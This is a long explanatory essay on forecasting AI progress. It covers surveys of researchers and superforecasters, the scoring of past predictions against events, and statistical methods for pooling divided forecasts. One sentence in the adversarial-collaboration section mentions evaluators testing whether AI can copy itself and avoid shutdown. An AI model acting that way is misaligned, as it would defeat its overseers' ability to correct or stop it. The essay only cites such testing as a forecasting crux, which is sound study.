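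Researchers also expect different speeds because they disagree about bottlenecks. Eleven participants discussed limits on computing power, which some regarded as an engineering problem and others as a possible barrier to explosive growth. If AI made 80% of research work ten times faster and the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments to run, took as long as before, research as a whole would speed up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6. If half the work took as long as before, the factor would be only about 1.8, and it could not exceed 2 however fast AI made the other half.

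In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

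The participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it had grown fourfold each year, it would have grown 4⁶-fold, or 4,096-fold, over the six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow 64-fold each year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting about a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from doubt about whether AI will be able to do such projects in time, and less from different views about what would follow.

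That conclusion depends on which evidence the participants imagined. When they assumed instead that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The study had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger study. The experts also weren't typical AI researchers, because the organisers had chosen them for experience in technical research or in forecasting AI, and all of them had forecast AI trends before.

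### Whether benchmarks measure useful ability

People who expect fast progress often point to METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. One frontier-company researcher in the 2025 interviews assumed that this length would double every four months, and thought five more doublings might be enough to reach tasks that take a person 40 hours. That would take 20 months, until about spring 2027. If the length doubled every six months, the average since 2019 according to Field's essay, it would take until early 2028. Disagreement about the trend's speed therefore changes the date by less than a year, while disagreement about whether the tasks resemble real research could change it by decades.

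Experts and superforecasters in the METR study agreed that they would learn little if AI outscored humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take about a day each. Many already expected this to happen by 2027. One participant thought that developers would train their models for the test, even if unintentionally, and that the models could score well without gaining broader skills. Another thought the tasks left out novelty and open-ended planning, which matter a great deal for speeding up research.

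A randomised trial that METR published in July 2025 showed how far test results could be from practical usefulness. Experienced developers took 19% longer to work on real issues in open-source software projects when they used AI tools than when they didn't. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reports that this surprised METR, the developers and experts who had tried to predict the result. The trial is a poor guide to current tools. The same article describes a growing feeling that AI speeds developers up by at least 50%, and says another trial of this kind is unlikely because developers now use AI so widely.

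Researchers can disagree in the same way about newer measures. According to Field's essay, Anthropic reports that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, but acknowledges that they probably aren't eight times as productive.

Both sides accept that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Field expects AI to improve faster at AI research than in other domains, partly because a program either works or doesn't. Sceptical interviewees replied that nobody can check in advance which research ideas will prove important. Whether the gap is a reason to expect acceleration or to doubt it depends on whether AI research is mostly programming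 or mostly choosing what to try.

### Eight weeks of argument

If researchers disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, with forecasts about risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt, in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

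The second attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at the project's funder.

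At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said the discussion had little to do with this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

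The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, and the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project. This is hard to reconcile with Field's suggestion that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity, at least for people who have taken part in a project like this one. But most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters rather than AI researchers, who might respond differently.

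The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

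The figure is small partly because of how probability works. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the participant's estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is still 25%. Anyone who expected the evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction should already have moved it. A single answer could still change the participants' estimates a lot, but they couldn't expect it to bring those estimates closer together.

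The two sides nearly agreed on the timing of one milestone but were centuries apart on another. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450.

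The institute says it can't yet explain the long delay in the skeptics' forecasts. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would continue to require people. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. The wording may have added to the gap, since one reader asked whether AI would count as the main force if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests.

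### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly, even though they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They think the timing of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital, for example, might need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, even if a suitable AI system were available today.

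People who expect rapid change can reply that AI that is capable enough wouldn't have to wait for existing organisations. People could build new companies around it, and AI companies could use it for their own research without persuading anyone else to adopt it. Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected AI companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use. In that case, AI could advance very quickly inside a few companies while hospitals and schools changed slowly, and both sides would be partly right.

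The METR study comes closest to separating this disagreement from the one about technology. Its participants also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that AI progress would speed up threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers, and expected people to intervene.

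Some of that gap may still come from different assumptions about the technology. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this, so the two groups weren't imagining equally capable systems. To isolate the role of institutions, the organisers would have to describe exactly what the AI could do and then ask how quickly the world would change.

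A belief that institutions set the pace should affect only some survey answers. The AI Impacts surveys asked about feasibility, not adoption, so a researcher who shares Kapoor and colleagues' view could give an early date for HLMI without contradiction. The same researcher should give low forecasts for LEAP's questions about how many working hours AI will assist or how many ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide.

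## How the forecasts have fared against events

AI Impacts surveyed published authors for the fourth time in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper describes the survey as the largest of its kind at the time, although 2,778 people had answered the 2023 survey. According to its subtitle, researchers expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought".

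Even the new forecast was far too late for one milestone. The median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054, roughly thirty years after the survey, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By Todd's account, AI solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*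 (2026).

The median date doesn't show how many respondents gave AI a good chance of doing this by 2026. Even a respondent who named 2054 could have thought an early solution possible. If they saw the same chance of a solution in every year, and a 50% chance by 2054, they would have put the chance of a solution by November 2026 at about 4%. One event can't prove a 4% forecast wrong, but it counts heavily in favour of anyone who gave a much higher figure.

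The 2023 respondents had done no better. According to VentureBeat, they expected a solution to a problem of this kind in 27 years, which would be about 2050. The 2023 and 2024 forecasts are too close together to show that researchers had become more pessimistic about mathematics, but there is no sign that they anticipated the breakthrough.

### Scoring the Millennium forecasts

LEAP's experts answered a similar question in late summer 2025, with about eight more months of progress to consider. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, gave 7% and calls his forecast "woefully off".

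Todd says almost no one predicted the progress in mathematics, and names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who did. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". But the top tenth of LEAP's experts, nearly 30 people, put the chance at 45% or more, which makes them a small minority but a larger one than Todd suggests.

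The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table shows the Brier scores of the experts' forecasts for 2027 under both possible rulings.

| Forecast for 2027 | Probability | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
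|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Upper quartile | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Top tenth (lowest answer) | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If LEAP's organisers wait for the Clay Institute's verdict, the institute's two-year waiting period means the question for 2027 will resolve as "no", absurd as that may seem now. Sceptics who relied on the waiting period would then earn nearly perfect scores for forecasting the institute's procedures, which is a different skill from forecasting AI.

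The optimists' forecasts were clearly better on whether AI could do the mathematics. Someone who had equally trusted a forecaster who gave this a 45% chance and one who gave it 3% should now trust the first 15 times as much on this subject, because the first considered the outcome 15 times as likely.

### Other milestones from the 2023 survey

For the narrower tasks in the AI Impacts surveys, Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. By this lenient standard, a milestone can be met up to a year before anyone demonstrates it, so the forecasts that turned out too late were off by more than the demonstration dates suggest.

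AI also learned to program earlier than forecast. Respondents in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code, such as a program to sort a list, in about 2027. Respondents a year later expected it in 2025. AI could arguably do this in 2023 and certainly could by 2024, so the 2022 respondents were wrong by three or four years about a task very close to their own work.

Other software forecasts fared better. The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model without help. Today's coding agents can probably do both. Reaching these milestones two years early is little evidence against the forecasts, because half of all milestones should arrive before their even-chance dates if the forecasts are accurate.

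The survey's definition matters more for publishable theorems, which the 2023 respondents put 22 years away. That definition requires AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals routinely and autonomously, and to come up with the theorems itself. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, but OpenAI's model worked through problems that mathematicians had already posed. On a strict reading, AI has done the part of the task that sounds harder but still has to show that it can choose what is worth proving.

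The respondents also got the order wrong. They expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years, prove publishable theorems after 22 and solve a Millennium-type problem after 27. AI solved a Millennium-type problem first, and no robot can yet wire a house unaided. This mistake is more serious than being too slow across the board because it suggests that researchers misjudged which tasks are hard for AI, and moving every date earlier would not correct it.

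### LEAP's benchmarks and revenue forecasts

Todd's review covers forecasts from about 18 months of progress, including several he made for LEAP after joining the panel in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, run by the research group Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The METR horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. The figures in the METR row come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the rest come from Todd.

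| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

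Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. AI passed the FrontierMath score he had forecast for the end of 2026 within five months. He had expected a score of 97% in 2030, and AI came within three points of that more than three years early.

The METR forecasts were out of date almost as soon as panelists made them. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and all three groups expected it to roughly double by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added results for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the arrival of three-hour tasks to April, so the expected doubling happened while most panelists were still answering.

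Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. On the METR horizon, however, superforecasters gave a slightly higher median than experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Both dates now look late. Todd thinks the horizon is on track to reach six hours by the end of 2026. Even if it then doubled only every eight months, it would reach eight hours in spring 2027.

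Two mistakes explain much of Todd's own error. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on these benchmarks like one from 10% to 12%, when it was as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score of 5% reaches 20% after a year and a half if it gains five points every six months, but 40% if it doubles every six months. People who extend the line by eye tend to expect the first result. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

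The timing of the review also favours the conclusion that people underestimated the pace of progress. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already be proven too low but not too high, because AI still had two months to reach it. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. A count of misses made before the deadline will therefore include too few overestimates, though this can't account for errors as large as those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

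### Forecasts that were closer, or too fast

Around the time of the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the following year. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a progress report published in May, says the respondents were "bullish" about RE-Bench, METR's machine-learning test. They expected that during 2025 AI would close most of the gap between its 2024 score and the best human score.

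By May 2025, the forecasts seemed to be on course. OpenAI's o4-mini, given 32 hours in total, had beaten the median human expert, though this is easier than matching the best human, and the result covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Some respondents also had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with strong reported results, while the survey was still open. Still, these respondents had not obviously underestimated AI, which shows that people in December 2024 could make reasonable forecasts one year ahead for a test with a known starting score.

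Todd found that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and by a small margin. His rule of thumb is that things they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes AI forecasts look much worse. The site grades the "loudest public predictions", and by September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 it tracks. Only one of the five had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

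These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Hit-or-miss scoring treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true, while Todd's rule counts the late one as a fairly good forecast. The verdicts also depend on which questions were chosen. People remember bold predictions with close deadlines, which are more likely to fail, whereas the LEAP questions Todd scored were mostly about numbers that were already rising quickly.

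### What the slower forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. Although 69% said their firm used AI, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

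The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected somewhat larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4%, raising output by 0.8% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. If the executives are right, the effects will still be too small to detect easily in national statistics.

A survey of 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 helps explain why the effect has been so small. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 55% of workers used AI for work less than once a month. Just 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for over half of the hours saved.

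None of this supports the late dates forecast for AI's abilities. Because firms adopt new technology slowly, a forecaster could have been right about GDP in 2026 and completely wrong about what the technology could do. Todd, for example, wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, but he still underestimated AI on most of the benchmarks.

The dates in several older forecasts have also passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, and respondents to the first AI Impacts survey gave a stricter version of HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Neither happened, as both groups had thought most likely. But these results are almost useless for telling good forecasters from bad ones. Someone who gave HLMI a 1% chance assigned 99% to the actual outcome, compared with 90% for someone who gave it a 10% chance, and that difference adds hardly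 any credibility to the more sceptical forecast.

### The fast end of the range

The *AI 2027* scenario was one of the most aggressive forecasts when the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. Todd now considers it one of the most accurate, because events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described. The AI Futures Project made that estimate itself, so it is not an independent assessment.

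The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also points out that the scenario describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median forecasts were later. Events could therefore happen later than in the scenario without the median forecasts having been too early.

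If events continue at the same speed relative to the scenario, the delay will be modest. An event the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028. This assumes the pace stays the same, but the scenario's most dramatic events involve a change of pace.

In November 2026, the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress keeps accelerating. "After all" refers to the shift during 2025, when many people who had forecast early dates moved them later.

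A forecaster should be willing to revise a date in either direction as evidence comes in, so the reversal isn't a mistake in itself. But it means the date depends heavily on the last few months of results. The project's good record on 2025 and 2026 is also weak evidence about the explosion itself, because so far the project has mostly forecast a trend that continued, and an explosion would break that trend.

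### From short-run misses to long-run dates

If people underestimated AI over 18 months, their forecasts of 2047 and 2116 may also be much too late, but we can't simply assume they are wrong by the same factor. The 2024 respondents expected to wait about 16 times longer for a major mathematical result than they had to. If the 2023 forecast for HLMI had been wrong by that factor, the wait would have been a year and a half instead of 24 years, and machines would have been outperforming people at every task since spring 2025, which has not happened.

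Some of the misses are probably larger than a fair sample of tasks would show, because researchers build benchmarks from tasks whose answers they can check, and AI companies compete to raise widely watched scores. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on tasks much closer to ordinary work. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers.

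AI's success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025, so its failure rate fell by about a quarter in 15 months. On FrontierMath, the failure rate fell from 60% to 6% in about nine months. Mertens and colleagues found little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. They describe AI progress as a "rising tide" that improves performance on many tasks at once.

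Their results don't support very late dates either. If recent trends continue, they expect AI to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The success rate rose from 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) to 70% (about 2.3 to 1) in five quarters, so the odds grew by a factor of roughly 1.56. Another five years of the same growth would bring them to nearly 14 to 1, or about 93%. However, success here means only "minimally sufficient quality", and the study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt, so an employer might need much more than that before replacing anybody.

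The misses in Todd's review are also related. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the METR horizon all measure what the same few models can do, which also partly determines revenue. Todd attributes his errors largely to one question, whether the faster trend would continue. If that question decided all the results, five misses in the same direction would be no more surprising than one. On five unrelated questions, forecasters who were equally likely to be too high or too low on each would be too low on all five only once in 32 times.

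AI assisted 5.7% of work by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most people had expected. For 2030, the median LEAP expert forecast 18% of work hours, which Murphy and colleagues describe as about four times the current level. If the two measures are comparable, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year to get from 5.7% to 18% over five years. Because that would be rapid growth, the early result doesn't show that 18% is too low.

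How far the missed forecasts should shift a long-run date depends mainly on the definition. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so the slowest task to automate sets the date. Suppose a researcher expected mental work to take 24 years to automate and physical work 20, and this year's results persuade them that mental work will take only five. Their HLMI date should move only four years earlier, from 24 years away to 20, because physical work would still take that long. Their forecast now depends more on the difficulty of physical work than on results from mathematics benchmarks.

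The definition of AGI that LEAP used in spring 2026 leaves out physical work, so the same researcher's date for it should move from 24 years away to five. The recent surprises therefore cast more doubt on the panel's median of 2050 than on the AI Impacts date of 2047, even though the panel's forecast is newer. Panelists made it before AI solved a Millennium problem and reached 94% on FrontierMath. But the definition also requires a high level of performance, and it covers many tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

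Researchers who expect AI to speed up its own development would object that mental and physical work can't be separated like this, since AI that can do research could also design better robots. If they are right, unexpectedly early progress in mathematics or programming means we should expect every later milestone sooner. Researchers already disagreed about this before these results came in, and 18 months in which AI mostly improved at checkable tasks can't settle it.

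## What a split does to a pooled forecast

Anyone who wants a single forecast has to combine answers from people who disagree. If most of the answers are close to one central value, the common ways of combining them usually give similar results. If the answers cluster around two values, these methods can give very different results, and the combined forecast may be one that no respondent gave.

### A median between two camps

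Suppose six researchers are asked for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and they answer 2029, 2030, 2031, 2068, 2070 and 2072. The median is 2049.5, halfway between the middle two answers and more than 18 years from any of the six.

If a seventh person answered 2028, the median would be 2031, and if they answered 2073, it would be 2068. One person's view would therefore make a difference of 37 years. The mean is steadier here, because the same two answers would move it from 2050 to only 2047 or 2053.

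Unlike the median, the mean can move a long way because of one extreme answer. Müller and Bostrom let people name any year up to 5000. If a seventh person answered 5000, the mean would rise to 2471, but the median would be 2068, the same as if that person had answered 2073. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, but in a divided group it depends heavily on how many people are on each side.

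A larger sample doesn't solve this. Suppose a field is split exactly in half between these two camps, and two teams each survey 101 people chosen at random. Half the time, the two medians will fall in different camps. If the surveys were a year apart, a newspaper could report that expert opinion had shifted by almost forty years even though nobody had changed their mind.

Averaging people's probability curves, as AI Impacts does, doesn't help much either. If each of the six is confident to within five years, the average curve reaches 50% in 2036 and stays there until 2063, so any year in between could count as the date with a 50% chance. Adding the extra early answer makes the curve cross 50% in about 2033, while adding the extra late one instead makes it cross in about 2066.

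The published HLMI dates are probably safe from jumps like these, since Adamczewski found no strong double peak in the HLMI answers. His histograms of the probabilities people gave for full automation did have two peaks, and the median of such probabilities would be sensitive to small shifts in opinion even if there were no camps. For example, if people's dates were spread evenly from 2050 to 2150 and each person were sure of their date to within five years, the median probability of automation by 2100 would be 50%. If everyone then moved their date ten years earlier, the median date would move by ten years, but the median probability would jump to 100%.

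### Three ways to combine probabilities

Now suppose five people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90% and five put it at 1%. The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, *N*:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ɴ) / *N* = (5 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.01) / 10 = 45.5%

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth forecasts in order, which are 1% and 90%, so it is also 45.5%.

A third method uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't: *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). A forecast of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The geometric mean of the odds is

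*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ɴ)^(1/*N*)

and the combined probability is *O* / (1 + *O*). In this example, *O* is the square root of 9 × 1/99, or about 0.30, which gives a probability of about 23%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so statisticians also call this method logarithmic pooling.

The table shows how the three results change if one person joins a camp, or if the late camp becomes more confident.

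| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90%, five at 1% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 23% |
| Six at 90%, five at 1% | 49.5% | 90% | 29% |
| Five at 90%, six at 1% | 41.5% | 1% | 18% |
| Five at 90%, five at 0.1% | 45.05% | 45.05% | 9% |

The usual argument for the median is that it has a good record and that a few careless answers can't spoil it. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives the classic example of a contest, studied by Francis Galton, where about 800 people guessed an animal's weight. The guesses varied a lot, but the median was remarkably close to the true weight. This result is reassuring when people make independent errors around one true value, but less so when half of them use a completely different theory.

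The mean is exactly right when forecasters are describing alternative situations, only one of which is real. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could be the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the chance of a "yes" is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the overall chance is 55%. Similarly, the early camp might assume that current methods will scale to AGI, and the late camp that they won't. If you find the two assumptions equally plausible and accept what each camp infers from its own, your probability should be 45.5%.

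*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, adds an argument from consistency. Suppose three experts forecast whether AGI will arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2080, or after 2080 or never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The mean for each period is a third, so the means add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each period 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. An analyst could scale these figures up to total 100%, but then the forecast for "before 2040" would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other periods.

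The main argument for using odds is that differences between very low probabilities barely affect the mean. In the last row of the table, the late camp considers AGI ten times less likely than before, and the mean falls by less than half a percentage point. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues that logarithmic pooling gives proper weight to experts' low probabilities. One reader of the forum post illustrated the problem with a lottery ticket. If nine people say it has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly suggest that the ticket is well worth buying.

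Another reader replied with a case in which the tenth person is right. Nine people put the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence at 1 in 100 million, because the sequence is long. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked up the sequence and found that every known variant of the Covid virus contains it. The numbers are the same as in the lottery example, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give a sensible answer in both cases.

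The best rule therefore depends on why the forecasts differ. A third reader simulated experts who followed the same stream of evidence but stopped at different times. Experts who had seen more evidence tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, did better than averaging probabilities. Tammet and colleagues show that the geometric mean is exactly right for two people with separate evidence who both report the square of the odds their evidence justifies, for example 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

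If two people have separate evidence and don't exaggerate, their combined forecast should be more extreme than either forecast alone. Suppose both start at 50% and different evidence takes each of them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%. Combining the ten AGI forecasts the same way would give odds of 1 to 161,051. That is far too extreme, because the method treats ten people who have read much of the same research as independent sources.

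The AI camps look more like the Cambridge example than like experts who have seen different amounts of evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of sharing arguments barely moved either side, which suggests that they disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and this favours the mean. The mean is also more practical, because a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, or undefined if anyone else answers 100%. Among respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey who gave probabilities, the median chance of full automation within ten years was exactly 0%. An analyst using the geometric mean would have to replace these zeros with some small number, and as the table shows, that choice could largely determine the result.

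### The error of an average

The mean has another advantage, which follows from simple algebra. Let *m* be the mean of the forecasts and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. We can split each person's error into the error of the mean and the person's distance from the mean:

*pᵢ* − *y* = (*m* − *y*) + (*pᵢ* − *m*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*pᵢ* − *y*)² = (*m* − *y*)² + (*pᵢ* − *m*)² + 2(*m* − *y*)(*pᵢ* − *m*)

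Now average this over everyone. The distances from the mean add up to zero, so the last term disappears. Rearranging the rest gives

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994).

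Suppose half of a group says 90%, the other half says 10%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. Every forecast is 0.4 away from the mean of 50%, so the variance is 0.16. The identity gives 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25, which matches the squared error of a 50% forecast.

The variance can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the group's members. But the mean can easily do worse than many of them. In this example, half the group scores 0.01 while the mean scores 0.25, and the same would be true if the event hadn't happened. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that in real forecasts, the crowd was more accurate than most participants in 73% of short-range cases, 71% of medium-range cases and 66% of long-range cases. In the remaining cases, about 30% of the total, a person picked at random would have had a better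 than even chance of beating the crowd.

The minus sign in the identity means that, for a given average error, more disagreement makes the combined forecast more accurate. If everyone in a second group says 50%, their average squared error is 0.25 and their variance is zero, so their combined forecast is as accurate as the divided group's. Disagreement lowers the divided group's combined error by 0.16, but this only offsets its members' average error, which is 0.16 higher than the second group's. Disagreement does help when the divided group is compared with one whose members are equally accurate on average. If everyone in a third group said 36%, their average squared error would be 0.41, the same as the divided group's, but their combined forecast would also score 0.41, rather than 0.25, because they had no differences to average out.

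Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) derives a version of the identity that separates shared bias from individual noise. Suppose everyone's date for AGI tends to be 15 years too late, and each person also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 years. One person's expected squared error is 15² + 20² = 625, so a typical error is 25 years. Averaging 100 people's dates shrinks the independent part to 20²/100 = 4, so the typical error is the square root of 229, or about 15.1 years, and averaging 10,000 people's dates would still leave an error of about 15 years.

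In a study of professional economic forecasters, Ferderer and Freedman report that consensus forecasts made late in the previous year missed all 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009. AI forecasters may also share habits. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, in which people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. If this bias is real, a larger survey would only reproduce it more precisely.

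### Disagreement and accuracy

The evidence is mixed on whether a wider spread of individual forecasts means a less accurate pooled forecast, since disagreement has several causes. Economists have studied the question for decades, because professional forecasters regularly publish predictions of growth and inflation that economists can check within a year or two.

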